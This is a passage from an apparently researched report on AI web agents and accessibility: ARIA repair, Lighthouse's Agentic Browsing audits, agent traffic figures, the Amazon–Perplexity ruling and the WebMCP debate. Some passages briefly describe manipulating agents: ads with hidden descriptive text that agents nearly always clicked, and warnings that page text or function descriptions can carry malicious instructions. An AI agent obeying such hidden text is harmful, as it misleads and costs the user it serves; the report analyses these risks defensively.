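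This could change quickly if the companies that make coding agents built checks into them. The contrast scripts cut low-contrast elements by two thirds with little apparent damage to features, and people using the coding agents wouldn't need to know what contrast is. A coding agent could also fix errors before a page is published, which is safer than altering a live shop. Checking that names and labels are accurate would help computer-use agents more than checking contrast.

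To settle the question, researchers would have to follow the same sites over several years and record when each team began to use coding agents. They could start with the 748 public website repositories that Huq and colleagues identified by the traces AI tools leave in them. Comparing those sites before and after their teams adopted AI with similar sites built without it over the same period would separate the effect of AI from the effect of pages growing larger. Companies that sell automatic repair could also publish how many of their fixes developers accept and how many still work a year later.

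In the meantime, WebAIM's existing figures provide a simpler test. The number of errors other than low contrast has barely changed since 2019. If repairs are outpacing new errors, that number should fall even as pages keep growing.

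## Do site owners have reason to improve their markup for agents?

A repair tool does nothing until a site's owner uses it, and most owners have left known accessibility errors in place for years. Some people expect agents to change this for commercial reasons. They argue that a shop can turn away all its blind customers without losing many sales, because they are a small minority, but an agent may be shopping for anyone. If agents can't find the "Add to cart" button, the shop may lose enough sales to notice. Kulikowski and More describe agents as an incentive for developers to return to accessible, semantic markup.

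Site owners' incentive to improve their markup depends mainly on how much agents buy. Suppose a shop sells $10 million worth of goods a year and agents place 1% of the orders. If faulty markup stops a fifth of those orders and half of the affected users then buy elsewhere, the shop loses $10,000 a year. An audit and repairs might cost more than that. If agents placed 20% of the orders, the loss would be $200,000, and most owners would fix the markup.

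### What OpenAI and Google advise

When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, it told website owners that the browser's agent would work better on accessible sites. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* FAQ recommended adding "descriptive roles, labels, and states" to buttons, menus and forms, following W3C's practices for ARIA. The FAQ didn't mention native HTML, although a native `button` element with text inside needs no ARIA. HTML5 Accessibility's *ChatGPT sez Build with semantics first* calls the advice to use ARIA one of the most troubling parts of the FAQ.

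OpenAI's advice on ARIA lasted less than a year. Its web address now leads to *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, a page that explains what to do with old bookmarks and doesn't mention ARIA. An owner who had reworked a site for Atlas would have seen the product retired within ten months.

Google's guidance is better for disabled people because it puts semantic HTML first and treats ARIA roles as a fallback. Some of it concerns agents that work from screenshots. Kulikowski and More tell developers to avoid transparent layers over controls and to keep the "Add to cart" button in the same place on every product page.

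Google has also built part of this guidance into Lighthouse, in an audit category called Agentic Browsing that is available from Chrome 150 (*A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready*, 2026). The audits check the accessibility tree, whether the layout shifts while the page loads, and whether the site offers functions through WebMCP. Google labels the category experimental and shows the number of checks passed instead of a score out of 100.

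The accessibility part reuses existing checks. In May 2026 the accessibility consultant Bogdan Cerovac read Lighthouse's source code and listed 33 of them. Most concern missing names or invalid ARIA. One detects controls that a keyboard user can reach but `aria-hidden` has removed from the accessibility tree, the same error that Kimi K2.5 introduced in the repair experiment. Cerovac (2026) reports in *Will agentic browsing scoring actually help accessibility for people?* that all 33 also appear in Lighthouse's ordinary accessibility audit, which includes other checks too. The table compares his list with WebAIM's six most common errors.

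| WebAIM's error type | Agentic Browsing checks that cover it |
|---|---|
| Low contrast text | None |
| Missing alternative text for images | `input-image-alt` and `svg-img-alt`, for image buttons and some drawings only |
| Missing form labels | `label`, `select-name` |
| Empty links | `link-name` |
| Empty buttons | `button-name`, `input-button-name` |
| Missing document language | None |

An owner could therefore pass all of these checks with pale grey text on every page. The checks also don't require descriptions for ordinary photographs, unless the photographs are links.

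The checks would also miss most of the faults in the T-shirt shop. They would catch the icon buttons with no names and the fields with unlinked labels, but not the generic box that acts as a button, the menu that is always marked as closed, the vanishing message or the swapped labels. An automated check would also pass a more dangerous example of wrong text that Cerovac gives from an appliance manual, where an image shows "110VAC" and its alternative text reads "230VAC".

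The audit may also give owners little reward for partial repairs. Attract Group, a software company that counted 38 rules in the audit's code, reports that a single violation is enough to fail the whole accessibility-tree check, so a shop that adds names to 29 of its 30 empty buttons would still fail.

Google justifies the checks by saying that agents rely on the accessibility tree as their "primary data model". This is true of some agents, but Google's own Computer Use tool works from screenshots.

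### How many visitors are agents?

Figures on automated traffic make agents look far more common than they are. Cloudflare, whose network carries more than a fifth of the web, reported in 2026 that over half of internet traffic was no longer human. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) presents this as a milestone for "agent traffic", but the figure covers all automated visitors, many of which are crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk and never try to buy anything. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for training AI models, up from 22% in spring 2025. More than 36% came from crawlers that combined training with search or other uses.

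Cloudflare also counts requests rather than visitors or time spent. Tom's Hardware points out that people still account for most of the time spent online, since a person watching a film generates far fewer page requests than an active program.

HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, defines agents as systems that move through pages, fill in forms and carry out transactions. According to its report *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), agents made up 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic on the sites of HUMAN Security's customers in December 2025. Training crawlers made up 74%, and programs that fetch current information for AI products made up 24%.

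Agents' share of all traffic must have been smaller still. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, an executive at HUMAN says that about half of the traffic the company sees is automated. AI-driven traffic is part of that half, so agents can't have been more than about 0.85% of the total (1.7% of 50%). The executive puts agents at about 2% of online traffic, but this is probably their 1.7% share of AI-driven traffic misstated as a share of all traffic.

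Agent traffic has grown quickly since then. HUMAN recorded an increase of 27% in August 2026 alone. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, another bot-protection company, measured a rise of 41.5% over the third quarter. HUMAN's most quoted figure, growth of 7,851% in a year, is less informative because it is measured from almost nothing in 2024.

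Most of this traffic is research. The next table shows which pages agents visited on HUMAN Security customers' sites, with August figures from the company's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026).

| Type of page | 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product and search | 77.0% | 80% |
| Account | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Signing in | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Checkout and payment | 2.3% | 2.1% |

By October, 85% of requests went to product and search pages, according to Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*.

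A checkout share of 2% doesn't show that agents rarely buy, because people also look at many products for each order they place, and HUMAN Security gives no comparable figure for human shoppers. But an agent that reaches the checkout may not complete the purchase itself. In an earlier analysis, HUMAN Security noted that most commercial agents needed a person to finish paying.

No published figure shows what share of online sales agents complete. As of mid-2026, no retailer had disclosed firm numbers, according to State of AI, an investor-run publication. It cites an estimate by the software company Salesforce that AI and agents influenced about 20% of online holiday sales in 2025, worth $262 billion, but "influenced" covers much more than purchases made by agents. Salesforce also reports that visits from links in AI chats grew by 150% to 428% a year, but those visitors are people, who can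 see a button even if the markup doesn't name it.

A shop today is probably closer to the $10,000 example in the earlier calculation than to the $200,000 one. An owner might still repair the markup now, betting that agents will soon buy much more.

### Would owners misuse ARIA?

The accessibility specialist Adrian Roselli expects OpenAI's advice to make the web worse for disabled people. Website owners have competed for attention from search engines for decades, and one of their tricks is to fill the alternative text of images with search terms. Blind visitors then hear a list of keywords where they need a description. Roselli (2025), in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, argues that once owners regard ARIA as a way to attract machines, they will treat it the same way. He predicts that "every button, link, and div will be roled up to redundancy at best". He had already seen `aria-label` attributes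 stuffed with keywords, and he imagines what might come next:

```
aria-roledescription="FREE no-cost free cheap free mouthwash lids"
```

This attribute replaces the role that a screen reader announces. A blind shopper who reached the control would hear the advertisement instead of the word "button". Sighted visitors, including the owner, would see nothing wrong.

Some marketers soon began to promote ARIA this way. Kick Point, a marketing agency, admitted that Atlas barely worked but still urged clients to add ARIA, partly because it supposedly improves search rankings.

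Advertisers could profit from misusing markup. Nitu and colleagues found that agents nearly always clicked a newspaper advertisement once it carried descriptive text that sighted visitors could not see.

Owners have one reason to avoid misleading markup that doesn't apply with search engines. A shop can profit when a misleading description leads a search engine to send it customers. But an agent has to use the page, so a shop that gives its quantity field a promotional name may lose the order. That risk discourages misleading names on the controls that complete a purchase, but not on product links, banners and image descriptions, where the owner wants to influence which item the agent chooses. Roselli's prediction is therefore most plausible on the pages that agents visit most.

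### Repairs in some places only

Even honest owners might repair only what brings in money. In August 2026, 98.5% of the agent traffic that HUMAN observed went to shopping sites (46%), news and other media sites (36.2%) and travel sites (16.3%). HUMAN's customers aren't a cross-section of the web, but a town council or a small charity has much less to gain from agents than an airline does. A shop owner might repair the product pages and checkout but not the complaint form, which disabled people also need.

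The owner may also never learn that an agent has failed. A blind customer who can't pay might telephone or write, or a lawyer might write on the customer's behalf, but an agent moves to another shop or reports the problem to its user. Visitor statistics seldom reveal such failures, as Zecchini noted, and newer data suggest that this problem is widespread. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, found no verified identity in 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions it observed between July and September 2026. Most owners therefore can't calculate their losses, so they rarely budget for preventing them.

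An owner might also wait for better agents. Cerovac suspects that models will use more tokens to work out what a faulty page means. The user or the AI company would then bear the cost of the fault, not the shop. The experiments with screenshots support the idea that models can work around many missing names, but offer less support when names are false.

Repairing ARIA labels does not help an agent that receives only screenshots of a page. Perplexity's Comet browser accounted for 40.7% of the agent traffic HUMAN saw in August 2026. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, according to the court's description in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). By October, Comet's share had fallen to 3.6%, and Meta's new agent, Muse, had reached 59%. An owner who tailors a site to the most popular agent may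 therefore have to redo that work two months later.

### Owners who want to keep agents out

Some owners would rather not serve agents at all. HUMAN's customers blocked a record 21.9% of agent traffic in August 2026, though they pay for bot protection, so the share across the whole web is probably lower. Most owners have neither invited agents nor shut them out. When DataDome sent ten kinds of automated test visitor to 21,491 popular sites, 65.3% of the sites let all ten in and only 2.4% blocked all ten (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*).

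In March 2026, Amazon won a court order barring Perplexity's assistant, Comet, from customers' Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned the order on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The judges reasoned that these laws apply to whoever accesses a computer without permission, and that an AI assistant is a tool rather than a person, so it is the customer who accesses Amazon when they use the assistant on their own machine.

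MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity. Perplexity's assistant can therefore keep shopping while the case continues in the lower court.

The ruling doesn't require shops to accept agents. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, emphasises that it is narrow. The judges decided only what "access" means under the two hacking laws and on the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and noted that Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers. Site owners can also block agents technically, though this is difficult with a browser that runs on the customer's computer and behaves like any other.

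An owner who wants to exclude agents has no commercial reason to repair markup for them, but deliberately making it worse would be a poor defence. Scrambled accessible names would hardly affect an agent that works from screenshots, but they would shut out blind customers, who depend on them to read the page.

### How the law compares

Accessibility law gives owners a different reason to act. The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive, has applied since 28 June 2025 to services such as online shopping, consumer banking, e-books and passenger transport. It also covers companies outside the EU that sell to consumers there. Service companies with fewer than ten employees are exempt if their annual turnover or balance sheet is no more than €2 million. Others can claim an exception where compliance would be a disproportionate burden. Each member state sets its own penalties. Consumers, or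 organisations acting for them, can complain to the authorities or go to court.

The Act protects people rather than agents, but it requires much more than agents need. In practice, companies usually show compliance through a European standard that incorporates WCAG, so they must address contrast, captions and keyboard operation as well as names and roles. The duty also applies however few customers are affected, so a single blind person can complain about a checkout even if no agent has ever visited it.

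The evidence that such laws change websites is mixed. In WebAIM's 2025 audit, government home pages averaged about half as many errors as shopping pages. This suggests that legal duties, which many governments have had for years, work better than commercial incentives, which are strongest for shops. But government pages are often simpler, which may explain much of the gap. The European Act hasn't produced a visible improvement so far. WebAIM's first audit after it took effect found more errors than the year before, though that audit covers sites worldwide and took place only eight months later.

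For a shop that sells in Europe, the law is probably a stronger incentive than agent sales for now, because the owner can read the requirement and name the possible penalty, but nobody can yet say how many orders the shop has lost because of an unnamed button. An employee who has failed to get accessibility funding by citing the law can now add lost agent sales to the request.

### A test with WebAIM's figures

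WebAIM's error categories can help show whether site owners are repairing markup because of agents. If they are, missing form labels and empty buttons should become rarer faster than low-contrast text, because an agent that reads the accessibility tree needs labels and button names but doesn't use contrast. Legal pressure should instead reduce all three errors, since WCAG covers them all.

The table applies this to the share of home pages with each error. The first column gives the average yearly change before agents were common, and the second gives the latest change. All figures are percentage points.

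| Error type | Average yearly change, 2019–2025 | Change, 2025–2026 | Latest change compared with the earlier average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast text | −1.0 | +4.8 | 5.8 worse |
| Missing form labels | −0.8 | +2.8 | 3.6 worse |
| Empty buttons | +0.8 | +1.0 | 0.2 worse |

The simple form of the prediction is wrong, because missing labels and empty buttons both became more common. They increased less than low contrast did, either because the incentive to serve agents limited them while something else, such as careless AI-assisted coding, pushed every error up, or because low contrast had its own reasons to rise, such as a fashion for pale text. Missing document language fell by 2.3 points, even though that fix hardly helps agents.

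One year of data can't show whether site owners are improving their markup for agents. WebAIM ran its scan in February 2026, four months after OpenAI published its advice and four months before Google announced its audits. Large companies often take longer than that to change a checkout. WebAIM's scan also counts a shop as faulty even if it labels nine of its ten fields. It covers a different set of sites each year and only their home pages, whereas the most valuable repairs would be on product and payment pages.

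A better test would measure the share of individual buttons and fields that lack names, which HTTP Archive tracks for buttons, and would follow the same sites for several years and compare industries. If agents are the reason names improve, the improvement should be largest on shopping, media and travel sites, while contrast on those sites should change no more than elsewhere.

Somebody would also have to read a sample of the new names, because an owner who adds `aria-label="best cheap T-shirts free delivery"` to an empty button removes one error from WebAIM's count. If Roselli turned out to be right, the count would therefore fall, which would look like an improvement.

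## Should agents use the same page as people or a separate interface?

Instead of repairing its "Add to cart" button, a shop can give agents a function that adds a product to the cart. WebMCP is the best-known proposal for such functions. Google and Microsoft engineers wrote it, and OpenAI supports it. Apple's WebKit team, which builds Safari's engine, opposes it and wants developers to repair the page itself, so that disabled people benefit too.

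### How a WebMCP function works

WebMCP calls its functions "tools". The T-shirt shop could register one like this:

```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "add_to_cart",
  description: "Add this T-shirt to the cart. Does not place an order.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      size: { type: "string", enum: ["S", "M", "L"] },
      quantity: { type: "integer", minimum: 1 },
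      printText: { type: "string" }
    },
    required: ["size", "quantity"]
  },
  execute: async ({ size, quantity, printText }) => {
    const cart = await shop.addToCart(size, quantity, printText);
    return `Cart: ${cart.count} items`;
  }
});
```

The description and the schema, which lists the values the function accepts, are for the agent. The `execute` part is ordinary code, and `shop.addToCart` stands for whatever the shop's own button already runs. *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide, divides the process into four steps, which in this shop would be:

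1. The page loads and registers the function with the browser.
2. The agent asks the browser what the page offers and receives the function's name, description and schema.
3. The model replies with a call to `add_to_cart`, giving the size as "M" and the quantity as 2.
4. The browser runs the `execute` code in the page, where the user is already logged in, and the agent receives the result, "Cart: 2 items".

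None of the six markup faults described earlier can affect the function call, because the agent doesn't use the page's controls. But a developer can make similar mistakes in a function. If the shop's developer swapped the descriptions of two functions, the agent would be misled as badly as it was by the swapped button labels.

This is WebMCP's imperative API, in which the developer writes the function in JavaScript. In the declarative API, the developer adds attributes to an ordinary HTML form and the browser generates the schema. So far, the specification defines only the imperative API.

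*WebMCP* is a draft specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group at W3C. W3C's community groups can propose technology but not set standards, so WebMCP is not a web standard. The current draft dates from 26 August 2026, according to Agile Brand Guide. Nabors (2026) points out in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that the design is still changing. The editors dropped two commands in March and later moved the whole interface from one browser object to another, so the earliest functions no longer match the draft.

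Chrome and Edge offer WebMCP as an origin trial, which lets websites use an unfinished feature with real visitors. The version numbers below come from *WebMCP, Web 문서를 읽는 AI 에이전트에게 사용 가능한 기능을 도구로 알려주는 웹* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers.

| Browser or engine | Support for WebMCP |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Origin trial, under way in version 149 |
| Edge | Origin trial, under way in version 150 |
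| Brave | Experimental |
| ChatGPT desktop app | Supported in the built-in browser, as "Site tools" |
| Firefox | None yet, but Mozilla is interested and was revising its position in October 2026 |
| Safari | Opposed |

### The case for a separate interface

Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) argue in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* that agents do badly on web pages because the pages are designed for people. A screenshot omits the choices in a closed menu, while the full HTML mixes them with irrelevant code. Existing programming interfaces don't solve the problem, because they usually offer fewer actions than the page and may let an agent bypass safeguards such as password prompts.

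Lù and colleagues propose an "agentic web interface", designed for agents from the start. They deliberately offer principles instead of a prototype. They say the interface should follow a common standard, keep people in control, limit what an agent can do, and provide only the information the task requires. It should also be cheap to host and easy for developers to maintain.

Their main example of cost is a page whose HTML runs to a million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, sending that page to a model at each of 20 steps costs about $40. But few agents need to read the full HTML at every step. If the agent instead received a 10,000-token accessibility tree each time, like those of the larger pages Vardanyan described, the same task would cost about 40 cents, so most of the saving doesn't require a new interface.

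A separate interface could also help people, because a site that could direct agents to it would have less need for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to prove that a visitor is human. Lù and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs have become harder as agents have improved, and that they shut out some legitimate users.

*Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) presents VOIX, a working system that implements these ideas. VOIX adds two HTML elements. A `tool` element declares an action, much as a WebMCP function does, and a `context` element gives the agent information, such as the current list of tasks in a project planner. A browser extension collects both and passes them to a model the user chooses.

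VOIX is meant to protect privacy by limiting what the website and the agent can each see. The website never receives the user's conversation with the agent, and the agent receives only what the website has declared, not everything on the page. The user can also switch off individual pieces of context, or run the model on their own computer so that no data leaves it.

Schultze and colleagues held a three-day hackathon to find out whether developers could learn VOIX quickly. The 16 participants ranged from beginners to experienced web developers. All six teams built a working application, including a drawing program, a workout planner and a project-management tool. Participants gave VOIX an average usability score of 72.3 out of 100, against an industry average of 68. With only 16 ratings, the margin of error is about 8 points, so VOIX may be no easier to use than average software. The teams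 found the code easy but had trouble deciding which functions were worth offering.

The researchers then timed 11 tasks in three of the applications. They compared VOIX with Perplexity's Comet and with the research framework BrowserGym running on GPT-5 mini. The table shows the times in seconds for six of the tasks.

| Task | VOIX | Comet | BrowserGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a blue triangle | 2.3 | 27.2 | 25.3 |
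| Rotate the green triangle by 90° | 1.1 | 89.1 | Failed |
| Create a week's workout plan | 14.4 | 229.5 | 1,271.0 |
| Start day 1 of the plan | 1.1 | Failed | 26.3 |
| Create a project task | 1.6 | 26.1 | 33.0 |
| Report on tasks in progress | 1.3 | 4.4 | 6.9 |

VOIX was faster on every task, but the teams had already written functions for these applications. An agent asked to do something the developers hadn't foreseen would gain much less. Schultze and colleagues acknowledge that functions copying single clicks save little time, while those completing a whole job fail when the user wants something slightly different.

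Explicit permission, the fourth claimed advantage, can favour the site over the user. Lù and colleagues say a site might let agents do less than people can. That could prevent an agent from deleting an account by mistake, but a magazine could also offer a function for subscribing and none for cancelling. WebMCP reduces this risk because it leaves the page in place, so an agent that finds no cancellation function can still look for a cancel button.

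### The case for a shared page

The WebKit team published its objection to WebMCP in June 2026. The team accepts that agents struggle with many pages, but it blames the pages' markup and wants the gaps closed in HTML and ARIA, where the fixes would also benefit people. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes the team's main principle, that an agent acting for a user is "in effect, assistive technology". The agent should therefore operate a site as the user would, and the site shouldn't treat it differently.

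WebKit's principle is about how sites should treat agents, and it doesn't depend on agents and disabled people needing the same things from a page. Their needs differ in several respects, as the comparison with screen-reader users showed. A site could still give an agent and its user the same page, even if the agent works from screenshots and the user listens to a screen reader.

The team also doubts that functions would be as reliable as their supporters expect. An agent has to choose a function by its name and description, but there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior", according to the WebMCP specification, quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*. Pages have the same weakness, because a button's accessible name also comes from the developer and may be wrong. The objection therefore doesn't show that functions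 mislead agents more often than pages do.

Grigsby wants W3C to adopt a slightly softer version of WebKit's position as a design principle. Web standards developers would first try to close a gap in HTML and ARIA, and consider something for agents alone only if that failed. He compares this principle to W3C's existing rule that users' needs come before those of website authors and browser makers.

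Gustafson proposes a more detailed compromise in *Improvements to the Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*. Developers would write labels and descriptions for people, and the browser would build the agent's version from them. Developers could add separate instructions for agents only where the human ones weren't enough. In the T-shirt shop, the owner would label the size and quantity fields properly and mark the form as available to agents. The browser would get the fields' names and permitted values from the form, so the owner wouldn't have to write them again.

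### How WebMCP's supporters reply

In August 2026, Dominic Farolino of Google, who co-wrote the specification, responded to the call for better HTML by asking critics for evidence that better markup would be enough. He pointed out that Apple's Siri operates Mac applications only through functions that their developers declare, even though Mac applications have a reputation for good accessibility. His reply appears in *Incubation* (W3C TAG, 2026), the public record of a review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which advises on whether new features suit the web.

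He also argued that many tasks don't fit a form. Someone using a picture editor might want to add an overlay, and someone browsing a shop might want to filter products without leaving the page. Yoav Weiss, who works on WebMCP at Shopify, made a similar point about shops. Shopify's functions search the catalogue, show a different version of a product, look up store policies and manage orders. He wrote that defining HTML for all of these would take years, and that developers would still want others.

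Idan Levin, whose company published a benchmark of WebMCP, made perhaps the strongest argument for a separate interface. Better markup helps an agent understand a page, but the agent still has to click, wait, read the page again and continue. In Levin's benchmark, agents that worked through the page used about 5 to 10 times as many tokens as agents that could call functions, and took 4 to 5 times as long. He argued that HTML detailed enough to remove these steps would contain the same functions under another name.

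ComponentBench supports part of this argument. Its pages had mostly good markup, yet agents still failed to set sliders or confirm dates. A function that accepts a price range would let them avoid the slider. But nobody in this debate has run the test Farolino asked for, which would compare a version of a site that offers functions with a version whose markup has been thoroughly repaired. Gao's comparison came close, and both approaches succeeded every time, but each was tested on a different set of actions.

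Weiss (2026), in *Why WebMCP matters*, adds that WebMCP is itself a way for people and agents to keep sharing a page. In the main alternative he describes, an agent communicates directly with the company's servers without opening the site. With WebMCP, the user can watch the page and take over at any point. He considers this the only arrangement in which "the web remains the web".

The two sides are therefore closer than they sound. Gustafson accepts extra instructions for agents as a last resort, and Weiss expects HTML to absorb some common functions eventually. They disagree mainly about what to do first. WebKit wants to start by improving HTML, while the WebMCP proposal is to offer functions now and learn from them what HTML lacks.

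### What W3C's groups propose

The TAG had not reached a conclusion when it published its thinking on 26 October 2026. It recognised that WebMCP could make agents faster and more reliable. But it worried about an "agent-only description of a page's functionality" that people and screen readers couldn't reach, and about sites that might eventually stop working for people altogether. Some members wanted WebMCP's declarative version finished first, because it builds on forms that people can also use.

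*APA Weekly Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of W3C's Accessible Platform Architectures group, records a proposal to keep WebMCP's information out of the accessibility tree. Participants feared that developers would fill ARIA attributes with text for agents, much as Roselli had predicted. They also asked whether the forms in WebMCP's declarative version would be visible to everyone or hidden from people.

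*W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, an October discussion paper from W3C staff (Le Hegaret, 2026), argues that agents will continue to use websites because companies are unlikely to build separate interfaces on the same scale. Browsers also already handle logging in and security, and they let a person step in. Le Hegaret only partly agrees with WebKit, though. He says ordinary HTML falls short for agents and that they would benefit from explicit descriptions alongside it.

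The W3C paper is firmer about ARIA. *W3C's AI Era Paper* (2026), a detailed reading by the accessibility site Accessibility.build, reports that the paper warns against optimising ARIA for agents in ways that disadvantage people. It also calls for the group responsible for ARIA to write guidance against misuse, such as placing instructions for a model in an `aria-label`. Its proposed nine-point declaration includes putting accessibility for people first and rejecting channels for AI that replace the human web.

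These are proposals for discussion, not W3C policy. Accessibility.build also criticises the paper for leaving disabled people out of its discussion of consent, payments and when an agent hands control back to a person. For example, if a blind user can't operate a confirmation box, they have no control over the purchase.

The paper proposes an Agentic Web Working Group to work out how WebMCP, HTML and ARIA should fit together. Unlike a community group, a working group can produce standards. KIberblick's *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web* (2026), a German trade article, describes the timing as good because few orders go through agents yet. De Vries's *Reflections from TPAC 2026* (2026) reports that a broad consensus for forming the group emerged at W3C's annual meeting in late October.

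Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, notes that the group's draft charter lists the Accessible Platform Architectures group and the ARIA group among those it should coordinate with. This gives accessibility specialists a way to comment while the design can still change, but it doesn't guarantee that the group will follow their advice.

### Would functions drain effort from the page?

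If agents can buy through a function, the shop no longer loses those sales when its "Add to cart" button is unnamed. The owner then has no commercial reason to repair the button, and only customers who use the page are still affected. This is the main worry of the TAG members who want the declarative form first.

A declarative WebMCP function starts from an HTML form, so its author has some reason to build that form well, but an imperative function can work perfectly on a page where every button is a generic element. TAG members discussed a demonstration in which a developer had written a field's minimum and maximum values into the instructions for the model. HTML has attributes for these limits, and using them would have helped people as well.

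So far, sites use the imperative form almost exclusively. Farolino reported about 172 million imperative registrations in Chrome's trial and about 20,000 declarative ones. He takes this as a sign of what developers want, but a page registers its functions again every time it loads, so a few busy sites could account for most of the total, and Shopify has deployed WebMCP to many shops. The ratio is also uncertain, because the minutes of a meeting that week mention a couple of million declarative registrations.

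The effect may be smaller than this. Agents still need the page when their browser lacks WebMCP or the functions don't cover their task. On a platform like Shopify, the company writes the functions, so they take no time from individual shop owners. And if a shop owner never meant to repair the button, the functions don't divert any effort from repairing it.

Nobody has measured whether these functions discourage accessibility repairs, but researchers could use Shopify's launch to find out. They could measure how often buttons and fields lacked names on Shopify's shops before and after the launch, and compare the change with that on similar shops on other platforms over the same period. If the functions discourage repairs, markup on Shopify's shops should improve more slowly than on the others, or get worse.

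### Could assistive technology use the same functions?

The schema already contains much of what a screen reader would need. The screen reader could announce that the T-shirt page offers "Add to cart", then prompt the user to choose a size (S, M or L) and enter a quantity. The user would fill in a small form generated from the schema, with no AI model involved. VOIX's browser extension already shows people which functions a page offers.

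This could help people get past some serious barriers. The woman in the diary study who spent three hours booking a flight by phone couldn't use the airline's city and date fields. If the site had offered a function for searching flights, her screen reader could have prompted her for the two cities and the date, however badly the airline had built its calendar.

WebMCP's documents conflict on whether serving assistive technologies is a goal. The specification's introduction lists them among the programs that can call a WebMCP function. But the proposal, as quoted by WebKit, describes WebMCP as "not designed for ingestion by accessibility technology". Andrew Nolan of Microsoft, one of the original authors, told the TAG that other technology could use the functions but wasn't necessarily the focus. In an April 2026 copy of the specification, the accessibility section had a heading but no text.

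If only agents can call a page's functions, disabled people will have to use an agent to benefit from them. A participant in W3C's accessibility group pointed out that some won't want to, for privacy or security reasons. Browsers could avoid this by listing the functions in a menu that anyone can open. Developers would then have to write names and descriptions that people can understand, and more people would see them.

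### Who checks that the page and the functions agree?

At present, the site itself must check that the agent's interface matches the page. Suppose the T-shirt shop adds size XL to its menu but forgets to update the function. An agent that relies on the schema will tell its user that the largest size is L, even though customers can see XL on the page. Schultze and colleagues call this kind of drift a main limitation of VOIX, especially in large, old applications, where preventing it would take discipline and new ways of testing.

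An automated audit can check that a function exists and has a valid schema, but it can't tell from the description whether the code adds a shirt to the cart or places an order. WebMCP lets a site mark a function as read-only, meaning it changes nothing, but this mark is also an unverified claim by the site.

Giving agents and people the same information is also safer. Text that only machines read can mislead an agent, through carelessness or by design, and the user has no chance to notice. Le Hegaret warns that attackers no longer need to insert code, because ordinary text on a page can carry malicious instructions. The same risk applies to hidden ARIA text and function descriptions.

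The safest design gives the page and the function a common source. Agentic AI Foundation's *Designing Websites for People and AI Agents with WebMCP* advises developers to have functions work through the page's existing controls. In the T-shirt shop, `add_to_cart` could fill in and submit the visible form, so the customer would see the size and quantity change. Gustafson's plan goes further by generating the schema from the form, so adding XL to the menu would also add it to the function.

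A shop can also test for differences by buying the same shirt through the page and through the function, then comparing the two carts. Customers can't do this before every purchase, but they can check the cart after the agent calls the function.
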